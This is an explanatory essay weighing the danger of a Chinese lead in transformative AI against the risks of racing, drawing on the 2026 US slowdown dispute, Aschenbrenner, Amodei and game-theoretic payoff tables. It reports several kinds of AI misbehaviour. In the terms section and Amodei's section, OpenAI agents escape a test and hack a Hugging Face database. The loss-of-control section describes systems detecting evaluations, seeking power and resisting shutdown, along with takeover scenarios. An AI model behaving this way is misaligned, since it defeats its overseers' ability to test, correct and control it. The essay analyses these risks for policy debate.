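# A China-led transition to transformative AI compared with the risks of racing

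## The two dangers being compared

In a China-led transition to transformative AI, actors under the authority of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) have the most capable AI when AI becomes transformative. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and military power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a US-led transition, American companies or the American government have the most capable AI at that point.

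A standard objection to slowing AI development in the United States for the sake of safety is that China would take the lead. On this view, a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of a race.

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears. America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. A country is always able to slow down alone, so "can't" must mean that America would lose more than it gained by doing so. This comparison of two harms is the claim to test. It is separate from any forecast of what China would do, though the forecast is one input to it.

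### Terms and outcomes

*Racing* means speeding up AI development to be ahead of a rival, and accepting more risk to do so. *Restraint* means slowing or pausing development for safety, alone or by agreement.

The main danger of racing starts with *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Misalignment can be a local problem. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that, to pass a test, broke out of it and hacked into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People noticed, and no catastrophe followed. *Loss of control* is the outcome in which misaligned AI permanently disempowers or kills humanity. People who worry about it usually have *superintelligence* in mind, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Transformative AI need not be superintelligent, since machines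 could remake industry and warfare while people were still better at some kinds of thinking.

Two terms help describe the fear of a Chinese lead. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, and *lock-in* is a state in which a regime or set of values can no longer change. Both matter to whether a political outcome could be an *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Loss of control counts as one under almost any interpretation, but domination by a state counts only if it is permanent and the future under that state is worth far less than it might have been.

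With these terms it is possible to pull apart three outcomes that the debate often runs together.

In a loss of control, no government is in charge. The nationality of the laboratory that built the system doesn't matter to the people who lose power to it, though it may have affected how likely the accident was.

One danger is domination by a single state, in which humans still control AI but one government uses it to overpower the others. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has this outcome in mind, and expects a Chinese superintelligence to demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the United States in permanent subservience. Sheehan doubts this, and says nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept. But he accepts that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each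 has reason to race whatever the other does, though both might do better if both slowed.

In another scenario, several powers have advanced AI and one of them is ahead. The leader gains wealth and bargaining power, but its rivals keep their armies and their own AI, and they can catch up. If China led in this way, the United States and its allies would have serious problems, but they could still influence the future.

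"China wins" can mean either of the last two, and people who use the phrase sometimes mean loss of control as well. In an online discussion, *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, one commenter says the usual concern is that a Chinese-controlled far future would be less valuable. Another has heard the same person cite the risk of AI takeover at some times and Chinese values at others, depending on the audience. A third attributes roughly two-fifths of the harm to a higher risk of misaligned AI taking over and three-fifths to a worse future if it doesn't. These are guesses by forum users. The third commenter also points out that China is more likely to win when the race is close, and that a close race probably means more racing and more risk. Some of the danger that seems to come from China may therefore come from the race itself.

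### What the answer depends on

Three quantities matter most: how much racing adds to the chance of losing control, how strongly restraint affects who leads, and how much worse a Chinese-led future would be. The last can be called the *value gap*, the share of a US-led future's value that would be lost if China led instead, assuming humans keep control in both cases.

The loss from restraint is roughly the change in the probability that China leads, multiplied by the difference in value between the two futures. A break-even formula compares that product with the risk that racing adds. Even a dreadful Chinese-led future gives little reason to race if a slowdown hardly changes who leads, and it matters little who gets there first if the two futures would be about equally good. The objection to slowing down holds only if both factors are fairly large or the added risk from racing is small.

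The AI policy researcher Erich Grunewald has argued that the choice is usually less stark than the objection suggests. Commenting on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, he wrote that people very rarely face a choice between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. He considered a choice between AGI in the United States alone and AGI in both countries a better but "still flawed" model. He added that the choice may instead be about the size of the American lead, with China getting AGI either 6–12 months or 3–6 months after the United States.

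If a safety rule delays American AGI by three months and China's progress doesn't change, a nine-month American lead shrinks to six months. The United States still gets there first, so it would be a mistake to count the whole difference in value between an American-led and a China-led transition as a loss caused by the rule.

Lead time still has value, though, partly for safety reasons. One participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* favours policies that widen the American lead because the United States could then spend more of it on safety without an international agreement. On that view, a shorter lead can raise the risk of losing control. The argument works only if the leader would spend the extra months on safety, and a country that has raced to build a lead may be reluctant to use it up.

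Grunewald's picture also stops applying if the pause is long enough, or the lead short enough, for the follower to overtake the leader. So the current gap between the two countries matters.

### Where the two countries stand

As of December 2026, the United States is ahead by about four to nine months on most estimates. This lead is the time since American models reached the level that Chinese models have now.

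Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to the research group Epoch AI, which tracks models on a combined index of capability. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In April, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

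Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might be gone. Kimi had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking, and it cost 40% less. But Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 with a newer model, and one ranking is a narrow test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found Kimi significantly below the latest frontier models on hacking tasks. The same month, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, also lagged behind the American frontier, though it was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release.

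Some measures make the race look closer. Epoch AI found that open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times instead cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7 percent (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). A percentage gap in performance doesn't convert neatly into time, so that figure may be consistent with a lag of several months.

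The most recent estimate, however, is that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months, under pressure from export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, November 27). Thompson notes that China is also significantly behind in computing power and data centres. Part of China's strength is its number of strong AI companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of them, though the group changes, against three leading American frontier companies.

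Two cautions apply to all these figures. First, CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek covers publicly released models, so it leaves out unreleased models in either country. Second, the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that the real gap may be widening because American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. If so, a seven-month lead could come to mean a larger difference in ability than it did in 2023.

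Current estimates of the distance span the longer and shorter leads in Grunewald's example. A short American delay would probably leave the United States in front, but a halt of a year or more might not if China kept its present speed. China could slow down too, though, because some of its progress depends on American progress and it would have less to copy during a halt. Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese firms distill from closed American models (Revell 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that the Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers.

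### The dispute of September 2026

The objection became central to American politics in September 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies asked for a slowdown and officials responded by citing China.

In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He went further in early September, saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing comes out on top and that nothing else would matter if China pulled away on AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

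Safety researchers were meanwhile warning about the technology itself. Pringle reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade "low" but put it as high as 10%. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement.

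Political leaders in Washington responded within days. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on September 13 that "we cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). President Donald Trump called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", Garekar reports. On September 15, Johnson repeated that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, with "serious national security implications for every American family". But he favoured independent auditors and more transparency from developers, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

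The officials' case does not explain why they would accept a voluntary slowdown. Johnson said in the same remarks that if the companies wanted to slow down, they should. A few days later, Pringle reports, Bessent said of the laboratories that "they can slow down any time they want to", and refused them a shield from legal liability. But if a slowdown hands China the lead, it does so whether Congress orders it or the companies choose it. Either the officials expected no company to slow down, or they objected to regulation more than to lost time. Amodei answered that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough.

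Beijing also rejected the companies' call. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering", and experts Qi interviewed described both American camps as trying to hold China back.

Bessent was already preparing to talk to the Chinese. Days before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, Bessent told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that the United States was open to discussing how to avoid shared risks. By November the two governments had a formal dialogue on AI. It provides for exchanges on testing advanced models and communication about serious incidents, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), but neither side has committed to slowing down.

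## The case that a Chinese lead is the greater danger

American officials usually treat the danger of a Chinese lead as obvious. The fullest explanation of it is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, two years before the September dispute. One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, sets out how a lead in AI could turn into control of the world.

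### From a lead to domination

The argument starts from the claim that superintelligence would speed up military research. A country that had it would in effect have billions of automated scientists and engineers, and Aschenbrenner expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. If he is right, a country one or two years ahead in AI would end up decades ahead in weapons.

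Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how decisive a technological lead of decades can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours, losing 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and a lead of months might be enough if AI began improving itself very fast.

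Unlike Iraq, the United States has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could defeat those too. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

This is the most speculative step, and much of the case depends on it. If nuclear deterrence survives, a leading China could still win regional wars, but it would struggle to dictate terms to the United States. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. They also cite analysts who think espionage would soon wipe out any advantage. But they add that a state that merely feared losing its deterrent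 might be quick to strike in a crisis.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who might turn on them, but a ruler with an obedient robotic army wouldn't need them. He says this worry doesn't depend on American values being better. He supports democracy because "I don't know what the right values are", and democracies can correct their mistakes. He admits that he doesn't know the CCP's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone, but he doesn't want the future to depend on that.

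### Cashing in the lead

Finally, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States needs a large lead so that it can slow down for safety. He expects serious trouble controlling superhuman AI, and thinks the leader may have to stop for perhaps six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power from capabilities to safety research. The United States could "cash in" part of a two-year lead to do this, but with a two-month lead it would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly race on.

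He dismisses an early treaty because, if a few months' advantage could decide everything, each side would be tempted to break it in secret and would know that the other was too. So he would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous weapons in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs.

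That guarantee would apparently leave the CCP in power at home, so even Aschenbrenner's good outcome wouldn't necessarily free people in China. His two futures differ mostly in what happens to people outside China.

Aschenbrenner has predicted technology better than he has predicted what governments will do. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach counted eight technology and infrastructure predictions that had come true by May 2026 and eight others that had failed. The failed predictions included a coalition of democracies and tighter export controls. This record is a problem for the plan to use a lead, which depends on governments to build the lead, protect it and then give some of it up.

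Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a similar plan, which he called an "entente" strategy, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to compete. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that other people privately call this strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He considers it fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's geopolitical preferences.

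Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, updates the idea with two scenarios. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies have time to set the rules. In the bad one, Chinese models are still a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster in its economy, army and security services. The gap is now four to nine months, which is closer to the bad scenario, at least on that measure.

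The paper's most concrete example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together by itself. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. This is a much smaller claim than Aschenbrenner's and easier to believe, because a government with exclusive access to a hacking tool for a few months could do great damage without gaining control of the world.

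### A slower pace, within limits

By September Amodei wanted to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second is that the agents that hacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

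Amodei's plan has three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. He stresses that pacing progress doesn't mean halting it, and that the United States shouldn't lose its lead as a result.

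This was a change from January, when Amodei thought slowing down was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026). But he didn't change his mind about China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which he sides with Bessent and says that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He therefore thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

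Amodei believes "an extra year or two" of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The present lead is too short to allow even one extra year. To gain that time, either the lead has to grow, which is one reason he wants to keep export controls, or China has to slow down as well.

The measures he has actually proposed would cause much shorter delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly better model to help build the next one. Eli Lifland estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that if the rule began in January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The American lead is probably long enough to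 cover most of that delay.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that no plausible American lead is that long. He would pause first and try very hard to reach a deal with China. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

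Others who fear a Chinese lead think Amodei has already conceded too much. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Elliot Leavy (2026) sees two ways to win, either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. He thinks the plan endangers both. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months, and Leavy argues that required tests and recalls would stop American companies from competing. Downloads do bring influence, especially in poorer countries, but calling both outcomes "winning" obscures how far a popular free model is from the military domination that Aschenbrenner describes.

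### Two reasons to fear a Chinese lead

In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei gives two reasons for his fear. Chinese projects would run risks of misalignment that American companies are "carefully preventing". And even if those projects avoided an accident, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

One fear is that Chinese developers would be less careful. Participants in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* suggest that censorship could hide early warnings, and that China has fewer whistleblowers, independent courts and journalists to restrain a reckless project. Anthropic says that few Chinese laboratories publish safety tests. Another fear is that a Chinese-led future would be worse even if humans keep control of AI. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi voiced this fear when he warned of Chinese efforts to "surveil and suppress us at every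 turn", as Fox Business reported in *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

A short formula shows how the two reasons fit together. Count a US-led future in which humans keep control as worth 1, and a loss of control as worth 0. Let *u* be the chance of losing control if the United States leads, *c* the chance if China leads, and *g* the value gap. The harm of a Chinese lead is then:

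(*c* − *u*) + (1 − *c*) × *g*

The first term is the harm from extra carelessness and the second is the harm from a worse future. Suppose *u* is 10%, *c* is 25% and *g* is 30%. Carelessness then adds 15 points and the worse future adds 22.5, which happens to be the same two-fifths to three-fifths split that the forum commenter gave. Now suppose AI is very hard to control, so that *u* is 80% and *c* is 90%. Carelessness then adds 10 points and the worse future adds only 3, because there is rarely a human-led future to make worse.

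It matters which reason someone has in mind, especially as some people switch between the two. The carelessness argument is about losing control of AI, so anyone who uses it to defend racing also has to count the risk that racing adds in the United States. Helping Chinese developers be more careful could also reduce that danger without beating China, but it wouldn't address the fear of the CCP's rule itself.

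### Who makes the argument

Many people who make this case would gain if others accepted it. Aschenbrenner turned his essay into the investment thesis of a hedge fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic sells the models that Chinese companies copy, and in its May paper it asks Washington to punish the copying, restrict China's access to chips and promote American AI abroad. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note.

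Amodei's position is more complicated, since he is asking his own industry to slow down. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time and was preparing to sell shares while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf adds in his newsletter that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. A slowdown that kept the companies in the same order would also benefit Anthropic by preserving its lead.

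Politicians openly argue from national interest. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In June 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain", according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (2026), a news story on Senator Jim Banks's website. American officials are supposed to put American security first, but a loss of American power isn't automatically a loss for humanity, and any comparison with extinction has to consider the harm to humanity as a whole.

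This means the argument has to be judged on its merits rather than on the authority of the people who made it, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Aschenbrenner may well have started a fund because he believed his own essay.

### What is a lead, and who would spend it?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining it. One country might lead in benchmark scores while another leads in cyber defence, robotics or factory use. Bauschard asks whether an advantage would work reliably outside a test, beat the other side's countermeasures and outlast the next model release. Drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, which no model provides by itself.

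This is a good objection to the way officials talk, but it is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who explains how an advantage in models could become one in weapons and expects robots to build the factories. Bauschard's point about manufacturing is also a reason to worry about a Chinese lead. If China has the stronger robotics industry, it might turn a lead in models into drones sooner than the United States would. Still, Aschenbrenner's explanation depends on AI improving extremely fast. If progress is more gradual, rivals have time to respond, and even Anthropic says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

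Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but treats the same AI as an obedient weapon of the state when discussing China. The two views can be consistent, since Amodei says "even if they avoid those risks". But faster AI progress makes a short lead more decisive and the technology harder to control. The leader, whether Chinese or American, is therefore most likely to lose control under the same conditions that make Chinese domination most plausible.

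The United States also might not use its lead as Aschenbrenner hopes. The opening post of *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* assumes that at some point a government would have to shut down profitable AI projects for everyone's good, and doubts that the United States is the country to bet on. Bessent's statements give that doubt some support. In May he called it "of utmost importance" to maintain the lead and said that the government didn't want to stifle innovation (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He did credit the lead with bringing Beijing into talks, which is part of what Aschenbrenner predicted, but using the lead as leverage doesn't show that the United States would give some of it up.

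There is some evidence on the other side. Amodei notes that the White House has encouraged companies to accept evaluators and has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But these steps slow AI development little, if at all, so they don't show what Washington would do if safety required a six-month delay.

One reply in the forum discussion is that a government with a comfortable lead would find it easier to stop than one in a close race. That seems right, but it leaves open how large a lead is comfortable. Aschenbrenner's example of a healthy lead is two years, several times what the United States has now. If Washington waits until its lead is that long before slowing down, it may reach superintelligence before then.

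## The case that losing control of AI is the greater danger, whoever leads

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both accept that advanced AI could escape human control, but they expect a careful leader with enough time to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect every builder to fail, at least with anything like today's methods. As the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests, they think an American superintelligence would kill Americans as surely as a Chinese one would, so the builder's nationality doesn't matter.

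Other critics of racing start from milder premises. Some think only that methods for controlling AI will probably come too late, and others think racing isn't worth the risk even for a country that expects to win.

### If nobody can control it

Rendall and colleagues, who cite the book, describe how control could fail. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that behaves well in training may therefore be pursuing a goal its developers never intended, and they might find out only after releasing it. The problem is harder to catch because frontier models can often detect when they are being tested. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, and a shutdown would interfere with nearly all goals. Even a system that isn't hostile might use up things that people need to live.

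If the chance of losing control is 98% under either country, then by the earlier formula, the harm of a Chinese lead can't exceed 2 points, even if a future under the CCP were worth nothing.

But on the same figures, the United States has little reason to stop alone, because everyone would still die if China carried on and built superintelligence. The pessimists therefore want to stop everybody. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes a 2023 article in which Yudkowsky urged governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares use the Second World War to show what people can do when the stakes are high enough. The Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's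 money.

Tegmark argues against the entente strategy from a less pessimistic premise than this. In *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), he says AGI will probably arrive before anyone learns to control it. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls this contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either finishes. He also thinks that if the West races, China is virtually guaranteed to race too.

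Tegmark wants both countries to develop "tool AI" instead, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. A company that wanted to build AGI would first have to give regulators a numerical safety guarantee, much as a jet engine needs a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Each country would adopt such rules to protect itself, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. He thinks AGI would be worth the wait if it took another couple of decades.

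Readers of the essay objected that this definition assumes the problem of control is already solved. Safety researchers are still trying to build "AI that people can control", and a controllable assistant could still help someone build an uncontrollable system. One reader doubted that tool AI could compete with more general systems. Tegmark later described a camp within AI safety that considers superintelligence inevitable and therefore wants its own side to build it first. If superintelligence is inevitable, his plan would only delay it, though safety researchers say they need more time.

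The evidence doesn't settle whether control will fail. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also cite a review from the same year by Rose Hadshar, who thought it hard either to be very sure that AI seeking power against its makers' wishes was a serious existential threat or to rule it out. This uncertainty is a strong reason for caution, but the evidence falls well short of supporting Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty.

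The builder's nationality could still matter if control is difficult but possible, because a careful builder would have a better chance of keeping control than a careless one. The online post *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* predicts that a leading Chinese project would put less effort into preventing an AI takeover, because far fewer people in China seem to grasp the risk. The author offers this as an impression. The post also predicts that any Chinese lead would be dangerously narrow, but a narrow American lead would be dangerous too.

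### Whether racing pays

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) ask whether racing is in a country's own interest. For much of the argument they grant that AGI may come soon and that the first country to control it could dominate the rest.

Some critics of racing think it is riskier than its advocates admit, partly because misaligned AI is only one of five dangers. Someone could misuse an obedient AI to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war. Rapid changes could accumulate until society broke down. People could also gradually hand over power to AI systems that each did what they were told. A technical solution to misalignment would leave these other four dangers in place. These critics call for laws, treaties and public debate, which require more time and openness than a race allows.

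Racing would also make safety research less useful. Much of that research tests whether a system is dangerous, and the results are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If racing doubles the speed of AI progress, researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it.

Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced AI, both as a subject to study and as a tool for doing some of the work. This is a reason to build more capable models, but also to spend longer at each level of capability before moving on.

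Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether winning the race would let a country dominate its rivals. A country with very advanced AI might be able to dominate one with today's AI but not one that was only slightly behind. A rival could also steal the leading model. They put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can keep out a determined and well-resourced state. A rival that couldn't steal the model might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Even if AI began improving itself very fast, the leader would be more likely to lose control of it, in which case no country would dominate.

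They summarise the argument in several payoff tables, which combine as follows. Higher numbers are better for the country concerned, and only their order is meant to matter.

| What happens | Racing advocates' view | After counting the risks | After doubting domination | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| The country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
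| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The country holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Racing advocates see this as the prisoner's dilemma that Sheehan described. In the final version, each country does best if both hold back, but it still does better to race if the other races.

In some ways the tables are biased toward racing. They give a country that holds back alone a payoff of zero throughout, even though it has less to fear if a lead is unlikely to bring domination. If that payoff were above 1, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival that raced.

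The weakest step is the last one, where the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. It relies on the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and rules that inspectors can verify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the Cold War superpowers managed to cooperate, but don't estimate how likely the United States and China are to do so.

They also take no stand on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. In 2025 they thought no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between the two countries.

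In October 2026, after the September dispute, Rendall and colleagues still thought it "far from clear" that there was a race. They noted that Washington had allowed some sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China. Rendall's two co-authors were Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, so the paper isn't independent support for their view.

### A race that defeats its purpose

Katzke and Futerman ask only what else follows from the two beliefs that motivate a race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are well informed, act rationally and put their own survival first.

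Their argument about control doesn't depend on how likely a loss of control is. Superintelligence could probably overpower every army and every rival AI only if it came from a very rapid jump in ability, because rivals could keep up with slower progress. A rapid jump would also give developers the least time to adapt their methods of control, and a system that could defeat the world's armies would be the worst possible one to lose control of. So if superintelligence would be powerful enough to make the race worth winning, losing control of it would be both more likely and more serious.

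Even if a country avoided such an accident, a rival that saw its own defeat coming might attack first, and whoever controlled the superintelligence at home might use it to end democracy. Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the United States could reduce the danger of attack by showing that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. That would be hard to show while seeking the kind of superiority that Aschenbrenner wants.

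Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the result depends heavily on the lone racer's payoff. If that payoff is 8 instead of 2, the required chance rises to one in three.

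The argument is strongest against people who share Aschenbrenner's assumptions. Anthropic fears that China could spend a few months hacking American infrastructure. That could happen without superintelligence or military domination, so the argument doesn't refute this concern. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

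A trust dilemma also requires both governments to believe in the danger. Carlsmith warns that an unconvinced government may rush ahead whatever the other does, and may not want an agreement. Trump has called the companies' warnings a hoax, so the unconvinced government could as easily be the American one as the Chinese one.

Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. That is harder to imagine now than it was in 2024, because companies now use their own models to help build the next generation.

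### Whether a lead would buy safety

According to Rendall and colleagues, a race carries three risks: the rival might win, the race might start a war, or AI might escape human control. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new and, in their view, could be far worse.

They use this to answer Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead would give the United States time to work on safety. His plan works only if China lets the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accepts American terms or is defeated with acceptable losses. It also requires an American government that wants a safety agreement by then, and they see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about safety.

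Aschenbrenner's best reply, in *Situational Awareness*, is that a tight race is the most dangerous kind. That is plausible, and Rendall and colleagues don't show that a short lead would be as safe as a long one. But a country can't count on getting a long lead by racing. Carlsmith notes that if everyone speeds up, even to have time to spare later, the leader may not gain much time.

Rendall and colleagues also propose that the United States share its solutions to misalignment with China, since no country benefits when its rival loses control of superintelligence. This would require less trust than a treaty. The United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

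Even this proposal depends on a judgement about Chinese rule. Better safety methods would make the CCP more likely to keep control of its AI. Anyone who thinks permanent CCP domination would be as bad as extinction would see no benefit in that if China led.

### How much weight to give permanent dictatorship

Rendall and colleagues think it is reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last, but don't compare that outcome with extinction in detail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set the comparison aside in a footnote, where they say extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance. Most people would probably agree, but how much risk a country should take to avoid a Chinese lead depends partly on how much worse extinction would be.

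Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants advocates of restraint to acknowledge this kind of trade-off. He worries that slowing down could cede ground to authoritarian regimes, and that a global system to enforce a slowdown could concentrate power. He thinks these dangers could outweigh the benefits of a slowdown even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

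A commenter on Tegmark's essay raised a similar objection, suggesting that the main disagreement is over whether loss of control is a bigger danger than nearly eternal authoritarianism. Tegmark answered that even someone who thought a future like *1984* much more likely than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. He argued that both countries would do better to build controllable tools and keep deterring each other as they do today. This is a good answer to anyone without such a plan, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks control is fairly likely, and it assumes that China would hold back too.

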